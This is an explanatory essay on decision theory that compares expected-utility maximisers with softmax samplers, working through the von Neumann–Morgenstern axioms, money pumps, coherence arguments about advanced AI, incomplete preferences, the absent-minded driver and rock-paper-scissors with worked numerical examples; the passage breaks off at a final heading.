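# Does rational behaviour require maximising expected utility, or can it arise from sampling actions?

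## What is the difference between maximising expected utility and sampling an action?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. The standard account has been expected utility theory since 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from a short list of axioms. The theory gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states the rule as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

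The philosopher Thomas Icard points out in *Why Be Random?* (2019) that people and other organisms often seem to act at random, and that engineers routinely add noise to their programs, which often improves them. An agent of this kind has a probability for each action and picks one as if by rolling a loaded die. Icard's opening case is a driver at a stop sign on an empty road, who would like to save time but fears a hidden patrol car. On the standard account, it makes sense for the driver to toss a coin only if stopping and driving through look equally good.

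### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The *actions* are taking it and leaving it. The *state* is what the walker knows of the situation, here a forecast with a 60% chance of rain. (Philosophers often use "state" for the fact the agent is unsure of, here whether it will rain.) The *utilities* are 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry but having to carry an umbrella, and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an *expected utility* of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it.

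The best action depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the utilities were 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes would be ranked the same, but leaving the umbrella would be the better action, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it. The choice of unit and zero point makes no difference, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which action is best.

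A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Taking an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half is a policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. Taking it nine times in ten when the chance of rain is 60% is a *stochastic* policy, meaning one that gives more than one action a positive probability in some state. A *maximiser* always takes an action with the highest expected utility, while a *sampler* draws its action at random from a distribution that depends on the state.

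### Three actions worth 10, 9 and 0

Suppose an agent can take action A, B or C, with expected utilities of 10, 9 and 0 respectively. A maximiser always takes A, so its average utility is 10.

A sampler's average utility depends on the distribution it samples from. Work on artificial agents usually uses the *softmax rule*, or Boltzmann policy, which chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β × value of a). The *inverse temperature* β sets how strongly the rule favours better actions. At β = 1, actions with utilities 10, 9 and 0 have weights e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, e⁹ ≈ 8,103 and e⁰ = 1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.731, 0.269 and 0.00003, so the average utility is about 9.73.

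| Policy | A (10) | B (9) | C (0) | Average utility | Entropy | KL divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser (β = ∞) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.00003 | 9.73 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Softmax, β = 0.1 | 0.440 | 0.398 | 0.162 | 7.98 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| Uniform (β = 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 6.33 | 1.10 | 0 |

At β = 1, the sampler loses an average of 0.27 in expected utility compared with always choosing A, nearly all of it from choosing B. It chooses C about once in 30,000 choices. At β = 0.1, it loses 2.02, of which 1.62 comes from choosing C about one time in six.

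So knowing that an agent randomises tells us little about how well it does. A cruder sampler that takes A with the same probability of 0.731 but splits the remainder evenly between B and C averages only 8.52. Poole and Mackworth explain more generally in their textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* that a rule that mixes the best action with blind random picks treats nearly good and hopeless alternatives alike, whereas softmax mostly picks the good ones.

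Nothing in the table can exceed 10, because the expected utility of a random choice is the weighted average of the utilities of the actions it mixes, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. Icard calls this the Bayesian argument against randomisation. The argument assumes that the agent can work out the expected utilities and that randomising itself changes nothing else. The second assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who will learn your strategy before moving, because you can expect to do better the more unpredictable you are.

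The direction is the same as in the table for a softmax agent that makes a long series of choices. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) works with Markov decision processes, models in which each action brings a reward and determines the probabilities of the agent's next state. The *return* is the total reward over a whole run, usually with later rewards discounted. In any finite process with ordinary discounting, raising β never lowers the softmax agent's average return.

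The effect of β depends on the scale of the utilities. Multiplying the three utilities by ten, to 100, 90 and 0, doesn't change the maximiser's choice, but softmax at β = 1 then picks A more than 99.99% of the time. Restoring the old probabilities requires cutting β to 0.1. As Pitis notes, we can infer only the product of β and the reward scale from choices, so the "right" temperature is undefined until that scale is fixed.

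### Entropy and KL divergence

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. The formula is H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a, the sum runs over all actions, and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is 0 when one action has probability 1, 0.69 for a fair coin, and 1.10 for a uniform choice among three actions, which is the maximum for three actions.

A softmax sampler is also a maximiser, which makes the two kinds of agent less distinct. It maximises average utility plus 1/β times the policy's entropy, a bonus for keeping its choices spread. At β = 1, the expected-utility maximiser scores 10 on this measure, the uniform policy 7.43, and the softmax policy 9.73 + 0.58 = 10.31, the highest possible score. Whether an agent should value the entropy bonus depends on the assumptions used to derive the softmax rule.

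*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution departs from another. Here it compares a policy π with a *reference policy* π₀, which is the distribution an agent starts from or stays close to. The divergence is Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which is zero when the two policies are the same. If the reference policy is uniform, the divergence is 0.52 for softmax at β = 1 and 1.10 for the maximiser.

Many designers of artificial agents replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of 1/β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π₀. The best policy then has probabilities proportional to π₀(a) × exp(β × value of a). Suppose π₀ favours the worst action, C, and takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, for an average value of 1.9. With β = 0.1, the probabilities become about 0.21, 0.19 and 0.61, and the average rises to 3.74. With β = 1, the agent almost never takes C, and the average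 is 9.73 again.

### What "rational" can mean

An agent may count as rational because its preferences obey the axioms, because it gets good results, or because it looks purposeful to someone watching. Maximising expected utility is not equally necessary for these three kinds of rationality.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are consistency conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries. Transitivity, for example, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey the axioms, one can assign utilities so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The sampler looks irrational by this standard, because it ranks A above B but still takes B a quarter of the time. Except when options tie, then, rationality in this sense does seem to require maximising. A defence of sampling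 could question how far the axioms apply. Pitis applies them only to chances that the environment imposes, and sets other conditions for the agent's own randomising.

Consistency does not guarantee good results. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) describes someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does, which is consistent. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV is the cause and 1% sure that it is not has beliefs that add up to more than 100%, but is far better placed to save lives. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a view like the first, which led to some 330,000 deaths by one estimate. Similarly, in the three-action example, an agent that wrongly believes C is worth 11 can consistently maximise expected utility and get 0 every time, while one that chooses uniformly at random gets 6.33 on average.

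In theory, inconsistent preferences cost people money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and go round for ever, which is called a "money pump". Arkes and colleagues found 107 articles on money pumps but no demonstration of a person being exploited in this way. They also went through 1,036 articles on preference reversals, where people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Only four tested whether the reversals left people worse off. In one of these, experimenters traded against people's reversals, and the reversal rate fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds.

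There is less evidence here than the totals suggest, because almost nobody had run the test. The nine rounds also support both sides. People do escape the money pump, but they do so by becoming more consistent, which suggests that consistency helps when someone is ready to exploit inconsistency.

An agent can gain by breaking the axioms if nobody exploits its inconsistency. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* discusses work by Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio, who describe animals that keep trying food sources that yield less than the best one. These choices look intransitive, but they are sensible because the animals are checking whether the environment has changed. If rationality is judged by results, it does not require maximising on each occasion, and the best behaviour depends on what the agent knows and what it faces.

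Maximising and sampling can also be compared by how purposeful the resulting behaviour looks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may credit a system with beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use this idea to measure goal-directedness in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They take a utility function, find the value of β at which softmax choice best predicts the agent's behaviour, and record how much better the prediction is than a uniform guess. In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

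For the policies in the table, this score equals the KL divergence from uniform. The sampler at β = 1 scores 0.52 out of a possible 1.10, so an agent can look quite purposeful without maximising. It can also look purposeful while doing badly. An agent that always takes C, the worst action, also scores 1.10, because MacDermott and colleagues let β go negative, and reliably choosing the worst action is as unlikely to happen by accident as reliably choosing the best one.

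A more sceptical paper, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In the cheese example, the score is exact once an observer has chosen cheese as the goal to test for, but the mouse's movements don't determine that choice.

### Procedure and description

So far "maximiser" and "sampler" have been names for patterns of behaviour. They are easy to mistake for names of mechanisms.

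An agent can maximise expected utility without calculating anything. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz stresses that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts to choose but not how the agent arrives at them. Calculating takes time and effort, so an agent that could turn left, turn right, or sit down and compute which is better will generally do better by just turning one way. Most people brush their teeth in the morning out of habit, without thinking about utilities, and the habit may well maximise expected utility with almost no effort.

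A sampler does not need to store utilities either. A jar could hold 22,026 balls marked A, 8,103 marked B and one marked C, with a ball drawn and put back for each choice. The draws would follow the softmax rule almost exactly for utilities of 10, 9 and 0 at β = 1, but the jar stores no utilities. An observer could describe it equally well with utilities of 100, 90 and 0 and a β of 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers raise the same objection to the axioms, that an agent's preferences can be represented by a utility function without the agent having one, since the same preferences also fit other representations.

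An agent can also use sampling to try to maximise expected utility. Brockbank, Holdaway and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Data, Beliefs, and Actions*, describe someone dressing for a party. The guest thinks of a few outfits, imagines a few ways the party might turn out, and picks the outfit that does best on average across those. The last step is maximising, but the choice varies between occasions because the samples do. Suppose an agent randomly picks two of the three actions A, B and C and takes the better one. It chooses A two times in three and B otherwise, with an average utility of 9.67, close to the softmax average at β = 1. An observer who saw only the choices would have trouble telling the two apart.

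In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) infer whether a system is better described as a "device", which maps inputs to outputs, or an "agent", which pursues a goal. They give the two hypotheses even odds, then update on how well each predicts what the system does. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, responds to the position on the board and can play well without searching ahead. It is not a borderline case, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a device description, which would have to list an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights.

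This gap between mechanism and description is largely why the question matters for artificial intelligence. Researchers often model a possible advanced AI as an agent with a utility function. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they justify this with theorems that equate consistent preferences with maximising expected utility. Today's language models normally produce text by sampling one word or piece of a word at a time. The arguments about maximisers may still apply to them, because a program that draws words at random can word its answer differently on every run and still bring about the same result nearly every time.

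## Do the axioms of expected utility forbid choosing at random?

The theorem that ties consistent preferences to expected utility rests on four axioms about lotteries. A lottery is any way of sharing out probability among outcomes, so a sure thing counts as one too. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the axioms precisely. In plain words:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
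- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X with a small enough chance of Z mixed in is still better than Y, and Z with a small enough chance of X mixed in is still worse than Y.
- *Independence*: if X is better than Y, then a chance p of X, and Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y, and Z otherwise. This holds whatever Z is.

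By the theorem, preferences can be represented by the expected value of a utility function if and only if they satisfy all four axioms. That function is unique except for its unit and zero point.

The axioms constrain an agent's preferences but not its actions. The three-action sampler could satisfy them all by ranking every lottery by its average utility. We can call it irrational for sometimes taking B or C only if we add a rule that an agent should take an option it likes at least as much as any other.

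### A mix is worth the average of its parts

Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and considers tossing a weighted coin that selects X with probability p and Y otherwise. If the toss is a lottery like any other, Independence determines how it ranks against X and Y. By Independence, replacing Y with X in part of a lottery, while leaving the rest unchanged, makes the lottery better. If we start with Y for certain and replace a probability p of Y with X, we get the toss, so the toss is better than Y. If we then replace the remaining probability 1 − p of Y with X, we get X for certain, so X is better than the toss.

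*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* gives a version of the axiom that also covers ties. X is at least as good as Y exactly when getting X with probability p and Z otherwise is at least as good as getting Y with probability p and Z otherwise. The same substitutions then show that if X and Y are equally good, the toss between them is as good as either.

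The expected utility of a policy π is lower than that of the best action by Σ π(a) × (best − EU(a)), where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a and "best" is the highest EU(a). No term in that sum can be negative, so the shortfall is zero only if every action with a positive probability is a best action. The softmax rule gives every action a positive probability at any finite β, so a softmax agent maximises expected utility only when all its actions have the same expected utility.

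The same holds for an agent that cares about whole histories (complete sequences of what it does and what happens to it). Suppose it gives every available action a nonzero probability at every point. At its last choice, it can be maximising only if all the actions have the same expected utility. Its last action then makes no difference to expected utility, so the same condition applies to the choice before it, and so on back to the first. The agent therefore maximises expected utility over histories only if it is indifferent among everything it might do. Even a 1 in 30,000 chance of taking C rules out every utility function that ranks A above C.

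All this assumes that the agent's coin toss is no different from other chance events, such as the weather. Pitis rejects this assumption in deriving the softmax rule.

People often mix their choices in practice. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) describes an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which 71% of participants chose different lotteries when asked the same question several times in a row. In another, by Rehbeck and Stelnicki, people could randomise between a larger and a smaller sum of money, and more than 70% of the mixes they made gave the smaller sum some probability.

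Adeney tested whether people like mixing lotteries for its own sake, which would violate Independence, or mix because their preference wavers. About 900 people could set their own mix of two lotteries, and later set a new mix of one of those lotteries and the mix they had made. Anyone who liked the first mix best should have put all the weight on it. Anyone who had put 70% on a lottery because they wavered but tended to prefer it should have leaned towards that lottery again. About half the mixes put everything on one lottery, and 75% to 80% of the rest fitted wavering. Very few fitted a taste for mixing. The wavering prediction is easier to satisfy, since any lean in the right direction counts, but people satisfied it significantly more often than random weights would. Most of them seem to have had an ordinary preference and acted on it unreliably.

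Suppose an agent likes mixing for its own sake, so it prefers a coin toss between X and Y to having either for sure. Once the coin lands on X, the agent has X for sure, so it would pay a little to toss again, and again after that. *On The Independence Axiom* explains this kind of problem using Peter Hammond's 1988 result that independence follows if an agent always carries out its plans and, at each point, considers only what can still happen. An agent can avoid these repeated payments by dropping the second condition. It plans to toss once and accept the result, and it keeps to the plan even when another toss looks attractive. Edward McClennen called this "resolute choice".

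So breaking Independence need not make an agent exploitable. The essay also takes the many theories that relax Independence as a sign that the axiom is too strong. This is weaker evidence because researchers designed some of those theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, to fit the choices people make, whether or not those choices are sensible. Relaxing Independence also doesn't always give an agent a reason to randomise. Under "betweenness", a weaker replacement for Independence, a mix of two equally good lotteries is still no better than either.

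### Trading with a sampler

The general claim of coherence arguments, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI* (2021) puts it, is that someone can manipulate an agent that breaks the axioms into giving up things it values for no gain. The usual example is a money pump, in which an agent with circular preferences pays for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start. A softmax sampler has no circular preferences, but a trader can still take its money.

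Suppose the sampler holds one of two equally good items, and a trader offers 100 times to swap it for the other, charging 1 unit per swap. Accepting an offer is worth −1 and declining is worth 0. A softmax agent that considers only the current offer accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^β).

| β | Chance of accepting each swap | Average loss over 100 offers | Chance of losing nothing | Average loss at the trader's best fee |
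|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 26.9 | 1 in 40 trillion | 27.8 (fee 1.28) |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.67 | 51% | 5.6 (fee 0.26) |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 2.8 (fee 0.13) |

A maximiser declines every offer. At β = 1 the sampler loses about 27 units on average, and its chance of losing nothing is about 1 in 40 trillion, so a loss is practically as certain as in a money pump. At β = 5 it loses about 0.7 units on average, and about half the time it loses nothing.

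The last column is less reassuring, because a trader who knows β can lower the fee until the agent finds it hard to tell a bad deal from a fair one. A fee of f earns the trader an average of f/(1 + e^(βf)) per offer, which is highest when f is about 1.28/β. At β = 5, the trader earns about eight times as much by charging 0.26 instead of 1. But in any choice between two options, a softmax agent's average loss is at most about 0.28/β, however much is at stake, because the agent rarely makes large mistakes.

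The loss also depends on what the agent samples. If it decides once, at the start, how many of the 100 swaps to accept, and applies softmax to the total loss, then accepting k swaps has a weight of e^(−βk). At β = 1 it loses 0.58 units on average instead of 27. But if it samples a complete plan, with a yes or no for each offer, it again loses 27 on average. Only one plan accepts no swaps, while 4,950 plans accept exactly two, and softmax gives each of them some probability. So the same β can lead to a small or a large loss, depending on how a designer divides up the options.

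### Whether behaviour can break the axioms

Some writers on AI safety have used coherence arguments to predict what advanced AI will be like. In Thornley's reconstruction, they claim that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue "dominated" strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility, because it won't pursue dominated strategies.

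Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. The "Dutch book" theorems concern bets that are certain to lose, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity. Money-pump arguments cover both losses and preferences, but they are not theorems, because they need assumptions about how the agent will trade.

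Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection: maximising expected utility rules out no behaviour. Any policy maximises the utility function that gives 1 to the action it picks after each history and 0 to every other action. Even a robot that only twitches is a maximiser in this sense, so calling an agent a maximiser doesn't show that it is dangerous.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo largely agrees with Shah. A traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return may simply enjoy the round trip, even though the payments look like a money pump. We could rule out that explanation by defining utility only over the state of the world at a single moment, but this would also rule out sensible goals, such as writing a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years,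 since no single moment shows whether the author has succeeded. The traveller also comes home older and with new memories, so the starting state never exactly recurs. Ngo later lost confidence in the definitions he had used, but he stands by the broad argument. By the same reasoning, watching the sampler pay for 27 swaps can't prove that it lost anything, because it might value the swaps themselves.

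Shah's construction is consistent with the earlier result that an agent which gives every action some probability maximises expected utility only if it is indifferent between them all. The construction applies to a single run of such an agent, not to its policy, because Shah's function needs the policy to pick one action after each history. A sampler does so only after its random draws are made, or if we count the state of its random-number generator as part of the history. We can then write down a function that gives 1 to everything the sampler did, but the next run will need a different function. No function that favours some actions over others makes the probabilities themselves optimal.

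Ngo also points out that these functions become unwieldy. If a sizeable share of an agent's actions are random, one of them will eventually contradict any simple utility function. A function that fits has to grow with the length of the run, while the agent may be just a short program with a source of random numbers. For the three-action sampler at β = 1, the entropy of 0.58 nats is 0.84 bits per choice, so a function that fits 1,000 choices must encode about 840 bits, none of which helps to predict the next choice. Ngo expects the reply that we could describe the agent as maximising a simple function, apart from a fixed share of random actions. That description is much better, but it describes an agent that samples.

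Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. Her argument depends on what goes on inside the agent. She imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we should expect the quarrelling couple to eventually decide and drive off. In another example, an assistant program might buy a $5 gym membership, upgrade to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then take $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer can invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the program's actual goal is for its user to have money and a good membership, it is wasting a dollar a week by that standard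 and has a reason to change.

The sampler is in the same position if it values each paid swap at −1. Grace thinks the pressure to become coherent can come from the agent itself, from the people or training process that shape it, or from competition with more coherent agents. AI Impacts adds that an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the problem, stands to lose enough to care, takes the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can change its own preferences.

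A softmax agent would most naturally reduce its losses by raising β. At a fee of 1, moving from β = 1 to β = 5 saves about 26 units over 100 offers, and moving from 5 to 10 saves less than 0.7. The incentive to raise β further becomes small long before the agent becomes a maximiser, although it would shrink less if traders kept lowering their fees. This fits Grace's modest claim. She notes that humans still choose inconsistently after hundreds of thousands of years, and she admits that it is unclear what should count as a creature's preference. Both she and Shah can be right, because her argument is about what is likely and Shah's is about what the mathematics proves.

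### Choosing between things that do not compare

The agents so far could compare all their options. Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, who prefers neither. If the two were equally good for this person, adding a dollar to the egg would make the person prefer it. If the person still has no preference, there is a "preferential gap" between the egg and the album, and the person's preferences violate Completeness.

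A gap in someone's preferences leaves room for random choice. The averaging argument counts against a coin toss because the toss falls short of the best option, but here neither option is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires Completeness, because they think rationality governs the judgements people make but doesn't oblige them to make one about everything. Most decision theorists do require that the gaps could be filled without violating the other requirements. The preferences about the egg and the album meet this condition, since any of a range of values for the album would fill the gap.

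An agent that tosses a coin at every gap can still lose money. Suppose it holds the egg and a dollar, and someone offers the album in exchange. It tosses a fair coin to decide. If it now has the album, someone offers the egg without the dollar, and it tosses again. One time in four it ends up with the egg alone, having given away a dollar for nothing. Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, shows that systematic randomising across gaps can lead to a money pump of this kind, and that an agent can avoid the losses by deliberately selecting one of the options. Randomising between equally good options doesn't lose money this way, because an agent that found the album exactly as good as the egg with the dollar would refuse to exchange it for the egg alone.

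Thornley proposes a remedy that still allows the agent to choose at random. The agent's policy is never to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It can toss a coin to decide whether to take the album, but once it has given up the egg with the dollar, it won't accept the egg alone. So an agent with gaps in its preferences can randomise safely if it remembers what it has passed up. Thornley proves that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later.

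The proof is less reassuring in practice because agents seldom know what offers are coming. Thornley replies that any loss would then be the fault of the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. That is a fair defence of the agent's rationality, but the agent would still lose money.

However, incomplete preferences don't justify the softmax rule. An agent with incomplete preferences can reasonably choose at random among options when no available option is better than any of them, but the softmax rule sometimes picks C, worth 0, when A is worth 10. The rule also requires a single number for the value of each action, which an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have. Incomplete preferences also don't seem to be the main reason people randomise. Adeney let participants skip a question and accept an undisclosed lottery instead, as a rough sign that they didn't know what they preferred, and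 they did so only 10% to 15% of the time.

### When calculating costs more than it gains

An agent may also have complete preferences but be unable to work out which action they favour. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. An ideal agent, which is certain of everything its evidence implies, would answer "181 and 457" at once, but almost no human could. Storage is also a problem, because an agent with beliefs about just 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions may need a probability for each of 2⁵⁰ (more than a quadrillion) combinations of answers.

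Where calculation is possible, we can work out how much effort it can take before it stops being worthwhile. Suppose one of two routes is 1 unit better than the other, and a traveller has no idea which. Picking either at once gains 0.5 units on average over taking the worse route. Working out which route is better gains 1 unit minus the effort of doing so, measured in the same units, so it is worthwhile only if that effort is less than 0.5 units.

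A coin toss does as well here as always going left, because the routes tie on what the traveller knows. If the traveller has a hunch that left is better, with a probability of 0.6, then going left gains 0.6 and the coin still gains 0.5. The averaging argument applies to rules as it does to actions: tossing a coin between two equally cheap rules cannot beat the better one. Limited computation is therefore a good reason to use a cheap rule, but it favours a random rule only where randomness is cheaper than any fixed rule that does as well. (An agent may have other reasons to randomise, such as a clever opponent.)

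That can happen when an agent can draw samples but cannot see the values behind them. Suppose it draws from the jar of balls that reproduces softmax choices at β = 1, and knows only that the most common letter marks the best action. Drawing one ball and acting on it picks A with probability 0.731. Drawing three and following the majority raises that to about 0.822, which increases the expected value by about 0.09 units. If the time or effort of each draw takes away more than about 0.045 units, the agent does better by drawing once than by drawing any larger number. An agent that draws once will choose B more than a quarter of the time, but each time it chooses the action most likely to be best given the ball it has seen.

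## When does a random choice beat every fixed one?

For a single choice, the averaging argument shows that a coin toss between two actions is worth no more than the better one. But a random policy can beat every fixed one when an agent has no memory, and so must use the same probabilities every time a situation looks the same, or when an opponent may have worked out the agent's probabilities. In these cases, the value of a random policy is not a simple average of the values of fixed policies.

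### Two cells that look alike

Suppose a robot stands in one of two cells, with a goal between them and a wall at each outer end. It can move left or right. It can sense only whether it has reached the goal, and it has no memory. If it always moves right, it reaches the goal in one move from the left cell, but from the right cell it bumps into the wall forever. If it always moves left, it gets stuck in the left cell in the same way. If it chooses each move by tossing a fair coin, each move has an even chance of reaching the goal, so it needs two moves on average from either cell.

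A biased coin can beat a fair one. If the robot moves right with probability p, it needs 1/p moves on average from the left cell and 1/(1 − p) from the right. If it starts on the left nine times in ten, the overall average is 0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p), which is lowest, at 1.6 moves, when p = 0.75. Moving right nine times in ten, to match the starting odds, would take two moves on average, the same as with a fair coin.

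*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a similar example with rewards. There are two states that look the same to the agent. In each, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves it where it is. The two actions swap roles between the states. An agent that always takes the same action therefore receives R at most once, and −R at every step after that. If R is 1 and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, its return is at best −8, while an agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin averages 0. The gap grows in proportion to R, so it can be arbitrarily large.

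Earlier researchers used random policies while an agent was learning, but always aimed to end up with the best fixed policy. That makes sense if the agent can see the whole state, because, as Pitis notes, there is then always an optimal fixed policy. But when two states look the same to the agent, even the best fixed policy can perform very badly.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he needs to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He has no way to leave himself a note.

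If he plans to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans to continue, he gets 1. No fixed plan takes him home. If he instead continues with probability p at each exit he reaches, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². Deciding by a fair coin gives 1.25, and the best value of p, which is 2/3, gives 4/3.

He has to toss the coin at each exit. If he instead tosses a fair coin once in the bar and obeys it at every exit, he reaches the motel half the time and the disastrous area the other half, for an average payoff of 0.5. Choosing at random between whole plans is an ordinary lottery, so the averaging argument applies to it.

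Piccione and Rubinstein also give a proof, which they credit to Isbell (1957), that tossing a coin on the road can help only if the agent might face the same choice twice in one run without being able to tell the two occasions apart. They call this absentmindedness. If a choice comes up at most once, the agent's expected utility is a weighted sum of that choice's probabilities, so putting all the probability on the best action can't lower it. For the driver, p is multiplied by itself, so the value is a curve that peaks between p = 0 and p = 1. Other kinds of forgetting, such as forgetting which turn you took earlier, don't have this effect. The robot in the cells is absentminded in this sense because it can face the same choice again after every bump.

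*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with three exits. The first two are worth nothing, the third is worth 10, and driving past all three is worth 1. The best policy is to continue with probability 20/27 at each exit, which has an expected value of about 1.83, compared with 1 for the best fixed plan.

The driver's case is famous mostly for what happens when he reaches an exit. If he follows the best plan, he reaches the first exit every time and the second two times in three, so at any exit he should think he is at the first with probability 0.6. If he uses that figure, the best p for the rest of the trip is 1/3 instead of 2/3. Yet he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. The only plan he would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, and that is worth just 1.19.

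Piccione and Rubinstein are unsure how to resolve this, though they think the driver should commit to the plan that was best in the bar. They also show that the conflict disappears if he treats his behaviour at the other exit as settled. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting call for different considerations but are not inconsistent. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that we should describe such problems so that no route passes through the same choice twice. The dispute is about how to reason on the road, and viewed from the bar, a random policy is still worth a third more than the best fixed one.

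### Rock-paper-scissors

Memory doesn't help you in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows your policy but not your next draw. With any fixed choice, you lose every round. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If you play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the opponent plays paper and you lose 0.3 a round on average. If you play each a third of the time, the opponent can do no better than break even on average.

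John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every finite game in which one player's gain is the other's loss has a value v. One player has a mixed strategy (a probability for each action) that secures at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that concedes no more than v on average. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. Without randomising, you can guarantee yourself only −1 (a loss), and your opponent can't be sure of conceding less than 1. By randomising, each of you can guarantee an average payoff of at least 0.

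Raising an action's payoff can make it rarer in the best mix. Suppose a win with rock in rock-paper-scissors gains the winner 2 points and loses the opponent 2, instead of 1 each. The best probabilities become 1/4 for rock, 1/2 for paper and 1/4 for scissors, so rock falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The bonus makes rock more tempting for both players, which makes paper more useful because it beats rock. A softmax agent that calculated its values against a uniform opponent would instead play rock most often.

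Randomising here stops an opponent from predicting your move, but it gives you no advantage against someone who is already playing the best mix, because every reply to that mix, including always playing rock, scores the same on average. Singh and colleagues compare the opponent's unseen move to the hidden state in their problem.

A population can also appear to mix when no individual chooses at random. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, study players who try each action once and then adopt whichever did better. In one game, action *a* earns 2 against *a* and 4 against *b*, while *b* earns 3 against *a* and 1 against *b*. In the standard mixed equilibrium, players choose *a* 75% of the time. When players try each action once, the share choosing *a* settles at about 62%. Each player sticks to one action, and choices differ across players because their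 trials turned out differently.

### Would a better memory do the same job?

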